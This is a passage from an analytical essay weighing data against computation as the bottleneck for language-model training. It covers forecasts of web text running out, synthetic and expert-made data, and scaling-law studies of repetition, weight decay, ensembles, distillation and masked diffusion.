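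Neither factor is far-fetched. Meta overtrained Llama 3-70B about tenfold in 2024, and a simple model of developers' costs and revenues suggested that a factor of up to 100 could maximise profit, depending on how demand responds to better models. Alibaba went further than Meta in 2025. It trained Qwen3-235B on 36 trillion tokens, and the compute estimate from Epoch AI implies that the model uses about 22 billion parameters for each token, which makes roughly 1,600 tokens per parameter. (The optimum of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters on every token, so it may not be the right baseline here.)

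Overtraining also suggests that developers find computation scarcer than text. If text were the scarcer input, they would not train on ten or eighty times the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to save on running costs. A developer who ran short of text could move back towards that ratio, or below it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging the model while keeping the dataset at 300 trillion tokens could bring gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before performance levels off.

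The 2022 version of the forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that good training data was about half web text and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of around 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can beat curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also showed that models can train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised it another two to five times. These two findings moved the forecast by four years, so the present one could easily move again.

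### The forecast in late 2026

Published training sets kept pace with the forecast until at least spring 2025. The figures below come from Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Release | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 2 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 |
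| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 |

The largest figure rose from 15 to 36 trillion tokens between April 2024 and April 2025, a 2.4-fold increase that matches the forecast rate. Llama 4 also learned from images, so its count may not all be text. Epoch AI has also published higher growth rates of 2.7-fold and 3.7-fold a year. At these three rates, growth from Qwen3's 36 trillion would reach 300 trillion between the end of 2026 and autumn 2027.

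That is weak evidence that the text has nearly run out. The models released in summer 2025 used less text than Qwen3, and the leading developers mostly don't publish their figures. The list also gives a figure of 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, four times the figure for Qwen3 and more than six times that for the smaller model OpenAI released the same day. I wouldn't put much weight on the gpt-oss-120b figure without an explanation of where it comes from.

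Computing budgets suggest a somewhat later date. A compute-optimal run with Grok 4's estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would use about 41 trillion tokens. In the forecast, the text runs out at a hundred times that budget. Budgets growing four- to fivefold a year would reach that level in around three years, which again gives 2028. With tenfold overtraining, a run on Grok 4's budget would already use about 130 trillion tokens.

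In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* revised the outlook. It says that general public text could plausibly run out before 2027, but that an overall data shortage is unlikely before 2030 because developers can also train on images, audio, video and model-generated text. Epoch AI suggests that images, audio and video might expand the stock of data tenfold or more. The 2024 paper had estimated that images and video together amounted to about three times the indexed web, and concluded that this was too little to prevent a bottleneck. Neither estimate is very reliable, because nobody knows how much text a second of video is worth.

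The 2026 AI Index doesn't seem to add an independent estimate. According to Stefaan Verhulst in Data Stewards (2026), its discussion of "peak data" gives a range of 2026 to 2032 for when data will run out, the same range Epoch AI gave two years earlier. He also cites its figure that more than half of new online content may now be AI-generated. If so, the web can keep growing without adding much human-written text.

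Researchers still mostly describe the data shortage as a future problem. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write that pretraining is likely to become limited by data. To study this, they have to create the shortage artificially by restricting their models to between 100 and 400 million distinct tokens. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compares training methods separately for scarce and plentiful text, because the best use of extra computation differs between the two. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research group Forethought, claims that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the gains from scaling up pretraining. That is plausible, but Forethought does not measure the reduction.

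### Turning computation into data

Developers have also found ways to make training data. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as a way of using computation to produce it. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks the answers against something such as a set of software tests or the known answer to a mathematics problem. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable, much as pretraining makes the next word of a web page more probable.

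Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 learned from tens of millions of tokens of checkable problems written by people and generated trillions of tokens attempting them, on the order of 100,000 for each human-written token. In the terms used here, the problems are the real samples and the attempts are computation per sample, so the method has a very large $k$. A brain-like algorithm would therefore have to beat a standard method that already uses extra computation to reduce the data it needs, at least on these tasks.

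Patel also points out that this works only if the model already has some chance of finding the right answer. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average for every correct solution. He says GRPO, a widely used algorithm, makes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. With 1,000 attempts, a model that succeeds one time in a thousand has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one correct solution. For a model that succeeds one time in a million, the chance is 0.1 percent. If $p$ is zero, more computation doesn't help and somebody has to show the model how to do the task.

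Developers therefore buy demonstrations from experts. Patel describes job listings for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research, and people to turn old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example solutions, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. Developers also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces with scored tasks. Forethought mentions that the start-up Mechanize builds these from real software, and reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

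Forethought distinguishes three things a developer may lack: more of the same kind of data (quantity), better demonstrations of skills the data already contains (quality), and data about skills missing from it (coverage). Epoch AI's forecast is about quantity, while the experts mainly supply quality and coverage. A developer could have 300 trillion tokens of web text and still have almost nothing on how an engineer decides which experiment to run next.

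Data quality gets harder to raise as models improve. Filtering and expert demonstrations raise the data towards the level of the best people, but beyond that level there is nobody to copy. Forethought expects developers to get past that level by having models think for longer, or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve, but thinks progress will be slower beyond it. The extra resources needed would largely be computation.

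The evidence that generated text is useful for training is weaker when there is no reliable checker. Villalobos and colleagues note that OpenAI reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, so generated text is plentiful. But a model that trains repeatedly on its own output can lose the variety of human text, and further training on that output can bring diminishing or even negative returns. According to Verhulst, the 2026 AI Index found that mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training but doesn't beat good real data, and that purely synthetic training works only in narrower or smaller settings.

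### Spending on data and on computation

In a 2024 article, Villalobos and colleagues offered a rough test of which input is scarcer. They observed that leading developers spent far more on computation than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It had not reversed by 2026. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts AI companies' yearly spending at billions of dollars on outside data, up sharply over two years, and tens of billions on computation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that computation accounts for most of AI companies' expenses.

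The true gap between spending on computation and spending on data is probably smaller. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reports guesses that companies use around 20 percent of their computation to generate data, which would add billions to each company's spending on data. This spending appears in the accounts as computation, but its purpose is to relieve a shortage of data. The time employees spend making data isn't counted as data spending either.

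Spending on an input can also be low because money can't buy much more of it, and the shortage can still hold back progress. Transformer quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading developers. One of its projects teaches models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and designing the tasks requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems. McIntyre says there are a limited number of them to hire, and that rushing the work produces "slop".

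General text is different because a developer could in principle hire anyone who can write, so the obstacle is cost. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and that their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Another of Patel's reasons for thinking that data is the main driver of progress is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, an estimate he attributes to Epoch AI. He argues that competitors can catch up because they can collect training data by questioning a leading model, but can't copy its developer's training tricks that way. This is reasonable, but Transformer describes the same practice as a way for smaller companies to multiply their computation severalfold. Both are right in a sense, because the leading developer used a lot of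 computation to make a model that gives good answers, and its competitors get those answers without repeating the work. Their catching up is therefore poor evidence that either input matters more.

Computation is also scarce, although its supply is growing quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and that most of the supply chain depends on its factories in Taiwan. AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity, comparable to New York state's peak demand. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre cost $35 billion, and that five companies hold around 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Anyone else who wants to try a method with a large $k$ would probably have to rent capacity from one of them.

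According to Epoch AI, world AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months in early 2026, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will need a rising share of that capacity unless developers run them for longer or use chips more efficiently. Training also competes with paying customers for computation, since large developers use an estimated 60 to 80 percent of theirs to run finished models, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI still thinks developers can overcome the limits on chips, power and data until 2030, and it regards investment as the biggest uncertainty. The evidence therefore shows that computation is expensive and controlled by a few organizations, but not that developers are about to reach a fixed limit, as they may with web text.

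### Which input is scarcer in each domain?

| Domain | Scarcer input | How firmly known |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Computation so far, text probably by about 2028 | The direction is fairly firm, the date is not |
| Mathematics and code | Computation where the model sometimes succeeds, new tasks and demonstrations where it never does | Fairly firm |
| Robotics | Data from real machines | Fairly firm, but mostly without measurement |
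| Clinical and laboratory work | Experimental results and access to records | Firm for clinical trials, less so elsewhere |
| Learning on the job | Records of the work, and permission to use them | Mostly argument |

In mathematics and code, a checker lets developers turn computation into training data, so more computation usually helps. But developers also need a steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing new from problems it always solves and can't start learning from those it never solves. McIntyre's experience suggests that people who can design such tasks are already scarce in some specialities. Models may be able to do much of this work, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

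Robotics has no existing source of data comparable to the web. Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. This is decent evidence that current methods need more data than anyone has, but it doesn't show how much more. Simulated practice can replace some real-world data, which can be slow to collect. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that the development of self-driving cars resembled AlphaZero's self-play but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each round can happen on real roads.

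Clinical and laboratory data often depends on processes that computation can't speed up. Epoch AI expects advances in basic biology to take several years to affect drug development, because laboratory experiments and clinical trials take time. To learn whether a drug slows ageing, researchers might have to follow patients for decades. A more sample-efficient method could learn more from each trial or need fewer patients, but researchers would still have to wait for the results. Some data already exists but is hard to get. Verhulst attributes the limited use of real-world data in clinical AI to persistent problems of governance and access. By contrast, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could learn from databases of structures that laboratories had already measured.

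Forethought argues that collecting data on ordinary jobs need not take long. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, a model would have around 300 years of experience to learn from. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, is more sceptical. He told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough data to begin, the first attempt would fail, and developers would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data.

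Companies may also refuse to take part, because a model that learns their methods could help their competitors. Forethought notes that AI companies win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data. It expects exclusive agreements to solve this, with each model working only for the company that supplied its records. Each model would then learn from much less data than if the companies pooled their records. If only one person performs a specialised role, there may be a single example to learn from, however many companies agree. With so little data, a large $s$ could be worthwhile even if $k$ is very high.

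## How much data can language-model training save by spending more computation?

The simplest way to save data with extra computation is to train on the same text again. Villalobos and colleagues used experiments from 2023 to estimate that this repetition multiplies the effective supply of usable web text by three to five.

### Training on the same text repeatedly

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. After four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens, their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, had a loss on text held back from training only 0.5 percent higher than after a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

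They summarised the results by putting an effective amount of data into the Chinchilla law. If $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats (epochs minus one), then

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right].$$

The constant $R^*$ determines how quickly repeated text loses its value, and has a fitted value of about 15. Each further pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. The total value of all passes approaches $1 + R^*$ times that of the first, so repetition can never make a corpus worth more than about 16 times its size.

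For a model of fixed size, the number of epochs is the compute-per-sample factor $k$, and the effective multiple is the data-saving factor $s$:

| Epochs ($k$) | Worth in fresh text ($s$) | $k/s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 42 | 15 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 16 | 6.3 |

The first few repeats therefore save data while adding almost no total computation. Villalobos and colleagues' fivefold cap corresponds to about six epochs, while their upper figure of fifteenfold would take 42 epochs.

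Larger data savings require much more computation. With only 100 million unique tokens, about what remains after filtering web text in Basque or Slovenian, the best result came from enlarging the model as well as repeating the data. This run used 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as a compute-optimal single pass, and around 7,000 times as many FLOPs. Muennighoff and colleagues modeled surplus parameters with a formula of the same shape, but with a smaller decay constant of about 5. Together, the two formulas imply that a model trained on 100 million unique tokens can at best do about as well as one trained with a compute-optimal single pass over a billion. That pass would take only 100 times the FLOPs of the single pass over 100 million, so this tenfold data saving has a $k/s$ of about 70.

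The formula also assumes that more passes over the data can only help or make no difference, but in some runs the loss eventually went up. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of those runs before fitting it.

### Weight decay and ensembles

The loss goes up because of overfitting, in which a model memorises accidental details of its training text that don't recur in new text. Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could perform with a fixed amount of text if computation were unlimited and overfitting were controlled. They restricted their models to 200 million tokens of web text.

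Results from the standard recipe soon stopped improving. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each model size, a tenfold larger model lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss was 3.75.

Kim and colleagues then increased the weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps enlarging it. This makes it harder for the model to memorise a detail that appears once. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best setting for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times as strong. At the learning rate used for those models, this removes 0.32 percent of each parameter per step instead of 0.01 percent.

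With weight decay tuned in this way, larger models were always better. The loss followed

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters, so doubling the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43. Since computation is free by assumption, Kim and colleagues compare recipes by such limits, which they call asymptotes.

An ensemble does better still. It averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, each with a different random starting point and document order. One explanation is that a single model tends to rely on just one of several features that would predict the text, while the members of an ensemble rely on different ones. Together, three 300-million-parameter models reach a loss below 3.43, the limit that a single model approaches as its size grows to infinity. Large ensembles did best when their members were trained for twice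 as many epochs as the best single model and with half the weight decay, so each member was somewhat overfitted.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 (measured) | 1 times |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 (extrapolated) | 2.29 times |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 (extrapolated) | – |
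| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 (extrapolated) | 5.17 times |

The figure of 5.17 comes from fitting a power law to the limits of several other power laws, and nobody can train the recipe it describes. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much data. Their best single model matched the standard recipe trained on 2.09 times as much.

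At 16 epochs per model, the number given by their rule for ensembles, those five models took about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. If the standard recipe could match them with a 600-million-parameter model trained for eight epochs on 750 million tokens, it would take about $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so $k/s$ would be about 6. Those settings for the standard recipe are a guess. A developer with plenty of fresh text also wouldn't need to repeat it, so the ratio of computation relative to training on fresh text is probably higher.

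### Distillation

An ensemble also takes a lot of computation to run, because every member has to process every token. Distillation reduces this computation by training a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger model or an ensemble (the teacher). Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models without any prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens.

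The best single model of that size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the student 3.36. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the parameters. Its loss was also below the 3.43 limit for single models trained only on the real text.

Distillation worked even when the teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model. The student beat its teacher and roughly matched the 3.43 limit, although the generated text added no information beyond what the teacher had learned from the same corpus. According to a theory that Kim and colleagues cite, the student acts as a hidden ensemble because it combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start. Kim and colleagues kept the real text in the mixture, which avoided the decline that other researchers have seen when models train on generated text.

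The gains carried over to tests of ability. On three standard benchmarks, the best ensemble outperformed the best model without strong regularisation by 9 percent on average. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models that used only 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent.

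They count this as a 17.5-fold data saving, but the model trained on all 73 billion tokens used settings from an earlier paper. With the 4 billion tokens, changing the batch size alone raised the average from 30.6 to 34.5, before any repetition or ensembling. Better settings might have helped the 73-billion-token model too, so the 17.5-fold figure probably overstates what the extra computation achieved.

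### The compute-data scaling law

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how the value of repeated text changes with scale. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, and then on up to 120 billion derived tokens, which are repeats or paraphrases of the fresh ones. With $D'$ derived tokens, their compute-data law is

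$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(U + \eta D')^{\beta}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{R^*}{r}\left(1 - e^{-r/R^*}\right), \qquad r = \frac{D'}{U}.$$

The token effectiveness $\eta$ is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. It starts near 1 and falls as derived tokens accumulate. Their total contribution $\eta D'$ approaches $R^*U$, so $R^*$ is the most that derived text can add, measured as a multiple of the fresh text.

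If $R^*$ is constant, this is the same formula for effective data that Muennighoff and colleagues used. Qin and colleagues found that it wasn't constant. For repetition, their fit gives

$$R^* = e^{10.93}\left(\frac{U}{N}\right)^{-0.42} N^{-0.41}.$$

At 20 tokens per parameter this is about $15{,}900 \times N^{-0.41}$. For a model with 600 million parameters, the ceiling is about 4.0, so unlimited repetition could make the text worth at most five times its size. For 7 billion parameters, the ceiling is about 1.5, which limits the text's worth to 2.5 times its size. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model trained had 600 million parameters.

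The ceiling divides training into three regimes, according to what limits a model of a given size. In the compute-bound regime, the model can still learn more from its text, so more passes lower the loss. In the data-bound regime, repetition has reached its ceiling and only new text helps. In the model-bound regime, there is so much text that neither more data nor more computation helps, and the developer needs a larger model. The compute-bound regime narrows as models and corpora grow.

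Extrapolating from this law, Qin and colleagues recommend four epochs only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and fewer epochs for larger models. The 8.7-billion-parameter run from 2023 gives some reason to doubt this recommendation. With the constants Qin and colleagues fitted, the law predicts a loss about 2 percent higher for four epochs on 44 billion tokens than for fresh text, but the measured difference was 0.5 percent. This comparison is loose because the two groups used different text and divided it into tokens differently. The law's typical error on repeated runs is also about 3.5 percent of the loss, which is larger than both the predicted and the measured difference.

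### When repetition starts to hurt

The compute-data law doesn't allow for a loss that rises with repetition either. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token as if it were fresh and then add a separate penalty for overfitting. In the simplest version, the law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

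The penalty increases with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. In a more detailed version, which fitted the runs better, it grows faster than linearly with each. Beyond some number of passes, the penalty outweighs the benefit of another pass, and larger models reach this point after fewer passes.

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers with extra computation to increase epochs somewhat faster than parameters. Under the new law, larger models and fewer epochs are better once the budget is big enough. Lovelace and colleagues tested both recommendations with 500 million unique tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. They scored the models by perplexity, which is $e^L$ and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The model recommended under the 2023 law, with 950 million parameters and seven epochs of training,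 had a perplexity of 19.3. The one recommended under the new law, with 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, had a perplexity of 17.7.

They traced the old advice to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had borrowed from the original Chinchilla runs. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in the 2023 single-pass runs. Refitting them raised this to 99 percent and brought the two analyses into agreement.

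Lovelace and colleagues also found that increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty coefficient $P$ by about 70 percent. But strong weight decay made results worse when the model saw each text only once. With 250 million unique tokens, the law predicted that strong weight decay would start to help above about $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. In a run at $10^{19}$ FLOP, it lowered the perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

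This is a small, measured example of a data-saving method that performs better only above a certain computing budget, in this case about 170 times the computation needed for a compute-optimal single pass over the same text. A developer who compared the two settings on a single pass would have rejected the one that works better when data is scarce.

Xu and colleagues saved a little more data by adding a second training task. The model predicts the next token from the ordinary text and also from a copy with random tokens masked, an idea from diffusion language models. Masking makes it harder for the model to rely on accidental details of the context. When added to strong weight decay, the second task helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Each training step processes the text twice, so $k$ is about 2 and $k/s$ is about 1.5.

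### Rewriting the corpus

A model might learn more from paraphrases of a document than from repeated copies, because a paraphrase expresses the same content differently. Qin and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite each document up to 16 times, in formats such as a table or a list of frequently asked questions.

Paraphrasing helped small models most. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fit puts the ceiling for a 30-million-parameter model at about 35 for paraphrases and 14 for repeats. For a 600-million-parameter model, the ceiling is about 0.7 for paraphrases and 4.0 for repeats. They recommend paraphrasing mainly for models of up to 600 million parameters trained on less than the compute-optimal amount of text, and expect it to be ineffective for models of about 7 billion parameters or more.

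These figures don't include the computation needed to write the paraphrases. A 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 billion operations to produce a token, and about as many again to read the source if the source and paraphrase are equally long. Training a 30-million-parameter model on that token takes only 180 million operations. Paraphrasing therefore takes about 38 times as much computation as training at the model size where it looks most attractive. For a 600-million-parameter model, it takes nearly twice as much. A developer who reuses the paraphrases can spread this computation over many models, but this doesn't help if there is only one training run.

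Qin and colleagues cite reports that rephrased text speeds up training by three to ten times. This speed-up is a saving in total computation only if it accounts for the computation used to rephrase the text. The model that did the rephrasing has usually been trained on other text as well, so some of the apparent gain in learning from a small corpus may come from knowledge outside it.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies less on outside knowledge. It finds pairs of similar documents in the corpus and trains a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. That model then generates new documents from the whole corpus, and the developer adds them to the training text. Ordinary training learns how words within a document are related, while this method also uses the relations between documents, such as two articles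 that explain the same idea to different readers. (An outside model still finds the similar pairs.)

Yang and colleagues trained models of 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, a larger scale than most work on scarce data. On question-answering tests, their method achieved up to about 60 percent of the improvement from having 20 times as much unique text. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, that gain is equivalent to having at most about six times as much unique text.

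The comparison matched the methods by the number of training tokens, which leaves out the computation needed to make the new documents. If the generating model has $N$ parameters, like the final one, reading a source token and writing a new one takes about $4N$ operations, on top of the $6N$ for training on the new token. Each synthetic token therefore takes about two-thirds more computation than a repeated one, before counting the search for pairs and the training of the generator. That increase is modest if the data saving is real.

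### The limit on saving data with larger models

All these methods change the training text or the training recipe. Enlarging the model without changing either also saves data, but only up to a limit, which Patel puts at a factor of about ten in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

The exponents of the Chinchilla law determine this ceiling. A compute-optimal run minimises the sum of a size penalty $A/N^{\alpha}$ and a data penalty $B/D^{\beta}$ for a fixed product $ND$. At the minimum, increasing $N$ by 1 percent and reducing $D$ by 1 percent leaves the loss unchanged, which means

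$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The size penalty is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data penalty. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its data penalty can grow by a factor of $1 + \beta/\alpha$ before the loss is back where it started. Since the data penalty is proportional to $D^{-\beta}$, the largest possible saving is

$$s_{\max} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

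The original Chinchilla exponents, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, give a limit of about 8.5. The corrected exponents give about 7, as before. The exponents that Qin and colleagues fitted to their own single-pass runs, $\alpha = 0.283$ and $\beta = 0.435$, also give 8.5. The starting budget doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for small and large models.

Patel goes too far when he adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, because the limit is very sensitive to small exponents. If both exponents were 0.1, the limit would be $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. But separate fits to real models have given exponents around 0.3 or 0.4, which supports his conclusion.

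A more serious objection is that the Chinchilla law fits poorly when data is scarce. It adds the two penalties, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, and found that larger models benefited more from extra text. This makes sense, since a very small model can't use everything even in the smaller corpus.

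Their alternative, SoftQ, combines the two limits before converting them to a loss:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}.$$

Whichever of size and data is more limiting dominates the sum, and $\rho$ controls how sharp the transition between them is. SoftQ describes the best loss after tuning the number of epochs and the weight decay, so unlike Lovelace and colleagues' law, it can't predict the effect of another epoch. Xu and colleagues fitted SoftQ to the smaller corpora and used it to predict the losses on 400 million tokens. Its typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' results with about a fifth of the Chinchilla law's error.

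A law of this kind gives a different limit for larger models. Take the simpler version in which $\rho$ is fixed at 1, which also fitted better than the Chinchilla law. For a single pass over fresh text, the same derivation gives

$$s_{\max} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\right)^{1+\alpha},$$

which is between 2 and 2.25 for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. SoftQ raises this to the power $1/\rho$, so $\rho = 0.5$ would allow a saving of about four or five times. The objection therefore makes the figure of ten unreliable, but it gives little support to the idea that a much larger model would learn from as little text as a person. That would require a saving in the thousands, and so a $\rho$ of around 0.1.

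### Does the saving last as the corpus grows?

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and estimated at least a fivefold data saving each time. For each recipe, they fitted the best achievable loss as $E + A/D^{\alpha}$. The exponents were all 0.23 or 0.24, and the values of $E$ ranged from 1.89 to 1.96. If two recipes have the same exponent and the same $E$, one needs a constant multiple of the other's data at every scale. $E$ should arguably be the same for every recipe, because any sound method with unlimited data and computation should reach the entropy of text.

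The compute-data law predicts the opposite for repetition. With its terms rearranged, the ceiling is

$$R^* = e^{10.93}\,U^{-0.42}\,N^{0.01},$$

so on the central estimates it depends almost entirely on the amount of fresh text. Ten times as much text reduces the ceiling by about 62 percent. For 100 trillion unique tokens and a model with 5 trillion parameters, the ceiling would be about 0.1. Repetition could then add only 10 percent to the usable web, instead of making it worth three to five times as much, and text would run out about a year earlier than forecast. This extrapolates the law by a factor of more than 3,000 in text and 8,000 in model size.

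The two predictions are partly compatible because they use different baselines. Qin and colleagues compare repeated text with fresh text, while Kim and colleagues compare their recipes with a standard recipe that already repeats its text. Repetition could therefore become less valuable while ensembles, which Qin and colleagues didn't test, kept their lead over it.

They conflict over weight decay, which both groups tuned. If the value of repetition falls towards zero, a developer using the standard recipe could make one pass over the data and lose almost nothing, so the 2.29-fold advantage of strong weight decay would disappear.

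Neither extrapolation is reliable. At 15 trillion tokens, the laws from Kim and colleagues imply that a fivefold data saving would lower the loss by only about 0.04. Their fitted values of $E$ differ by up to 0.07, so a small error in those values could eliminate the gain or more than double it. Xu and colleagues obtained a law with an $E$ of 0.31 from similar experiments, and it fits well in the range they tested. The data seem to provide very little evidence about what happens far outside that range.

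The compute-data law has similar problems. Removing the 15 worst-fitting of 356 runs changed the exponent on model size from −0.63 to −0.41. In the other direction, Yan and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in linear regression, larger datasets can be repeated more times before the repeats lose their value.

| Experiments | Largest model (parameters) | Most unique tokens | Effect of unlimited repetition in the fitted law |
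|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 178 billion | Text worth up to 16 times its size |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion | Not modelled, epochs tuned |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 30 billion | A ceiling that falls as the corpus grows |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1 billion in the main runs | 6 billion | Loss eventually rises |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million | Not modelled, epochs tuned |

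Even the largest of these corpora is about 200 times smaller than Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens. The 8.7-billion-parameter run is the best evidence that repeating data a few times still works at a moderately large scale, and it suggests the decline is slower than the compute-data law implies. Nobody has published a comparable test of ensembles or very strong weight decay.

The answer affects how good a brain-like algorithm would have to be. If the fivefold saving lasts, the algorithm needs an $s$ above 5 to beat a standard method that has run out of text. If repetition stops working at scale and nothing replaces it, an $s$ of 2 could eventually be enough. Researchers have mostly measured savings between 1.3-fold and about fivefold from spending more computation on ordinary language models, far below the factor estimated for a child from word counts.

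## Has a data-saving, compute-hungry method overtaken the standard one?

In 2025 two research groups reported that masked diffusion language models outperform ordinary ones when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. These models are transformers that learn by the usual adjustment of parameters and differ only in their prediction task, so they aren't brain-like. But researchers have trained hundreds of them on limited text, which provides a rare empirical test of whether a method can outperform the standard one by using less data and more computation.

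### How masked diffusion models train

A masked diffusion model fills in blanks rather than working from left to right like an ordinary language model. For each piece of training text, the procedure picks a masking rate at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, it starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps.

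Left-to-right training on a six-word sentence requires the same six predictions on every pass. Masking can hide the words of that sentence in 64 different combinations, and a text of $L$ tokens has $2^L$. A second pass will therefore almost certainly have different blanks from the first, so answers memorised from the first pass are less useful. Although random masking adds no new information, it acts like extra data by making the text harder to memorise, just as cropping and flipping photographs does for image models.

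Because of this variety, a masked model learns less from each pass. A left-to-right model learns from every token, while a masked model learns only from the hidden ones, about half on average. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that practising many orders also keeps a model from specialising in one.

In earlier experiments where models saw each text only once, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much computation to match a left-to-right model's loss. In compute-optimal training, 16 times the computation means roughly four times the parameters and four times the text. So when fresh text is plentiful, masked diffusion needs more data as well as more computation.

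### Results with repeated text

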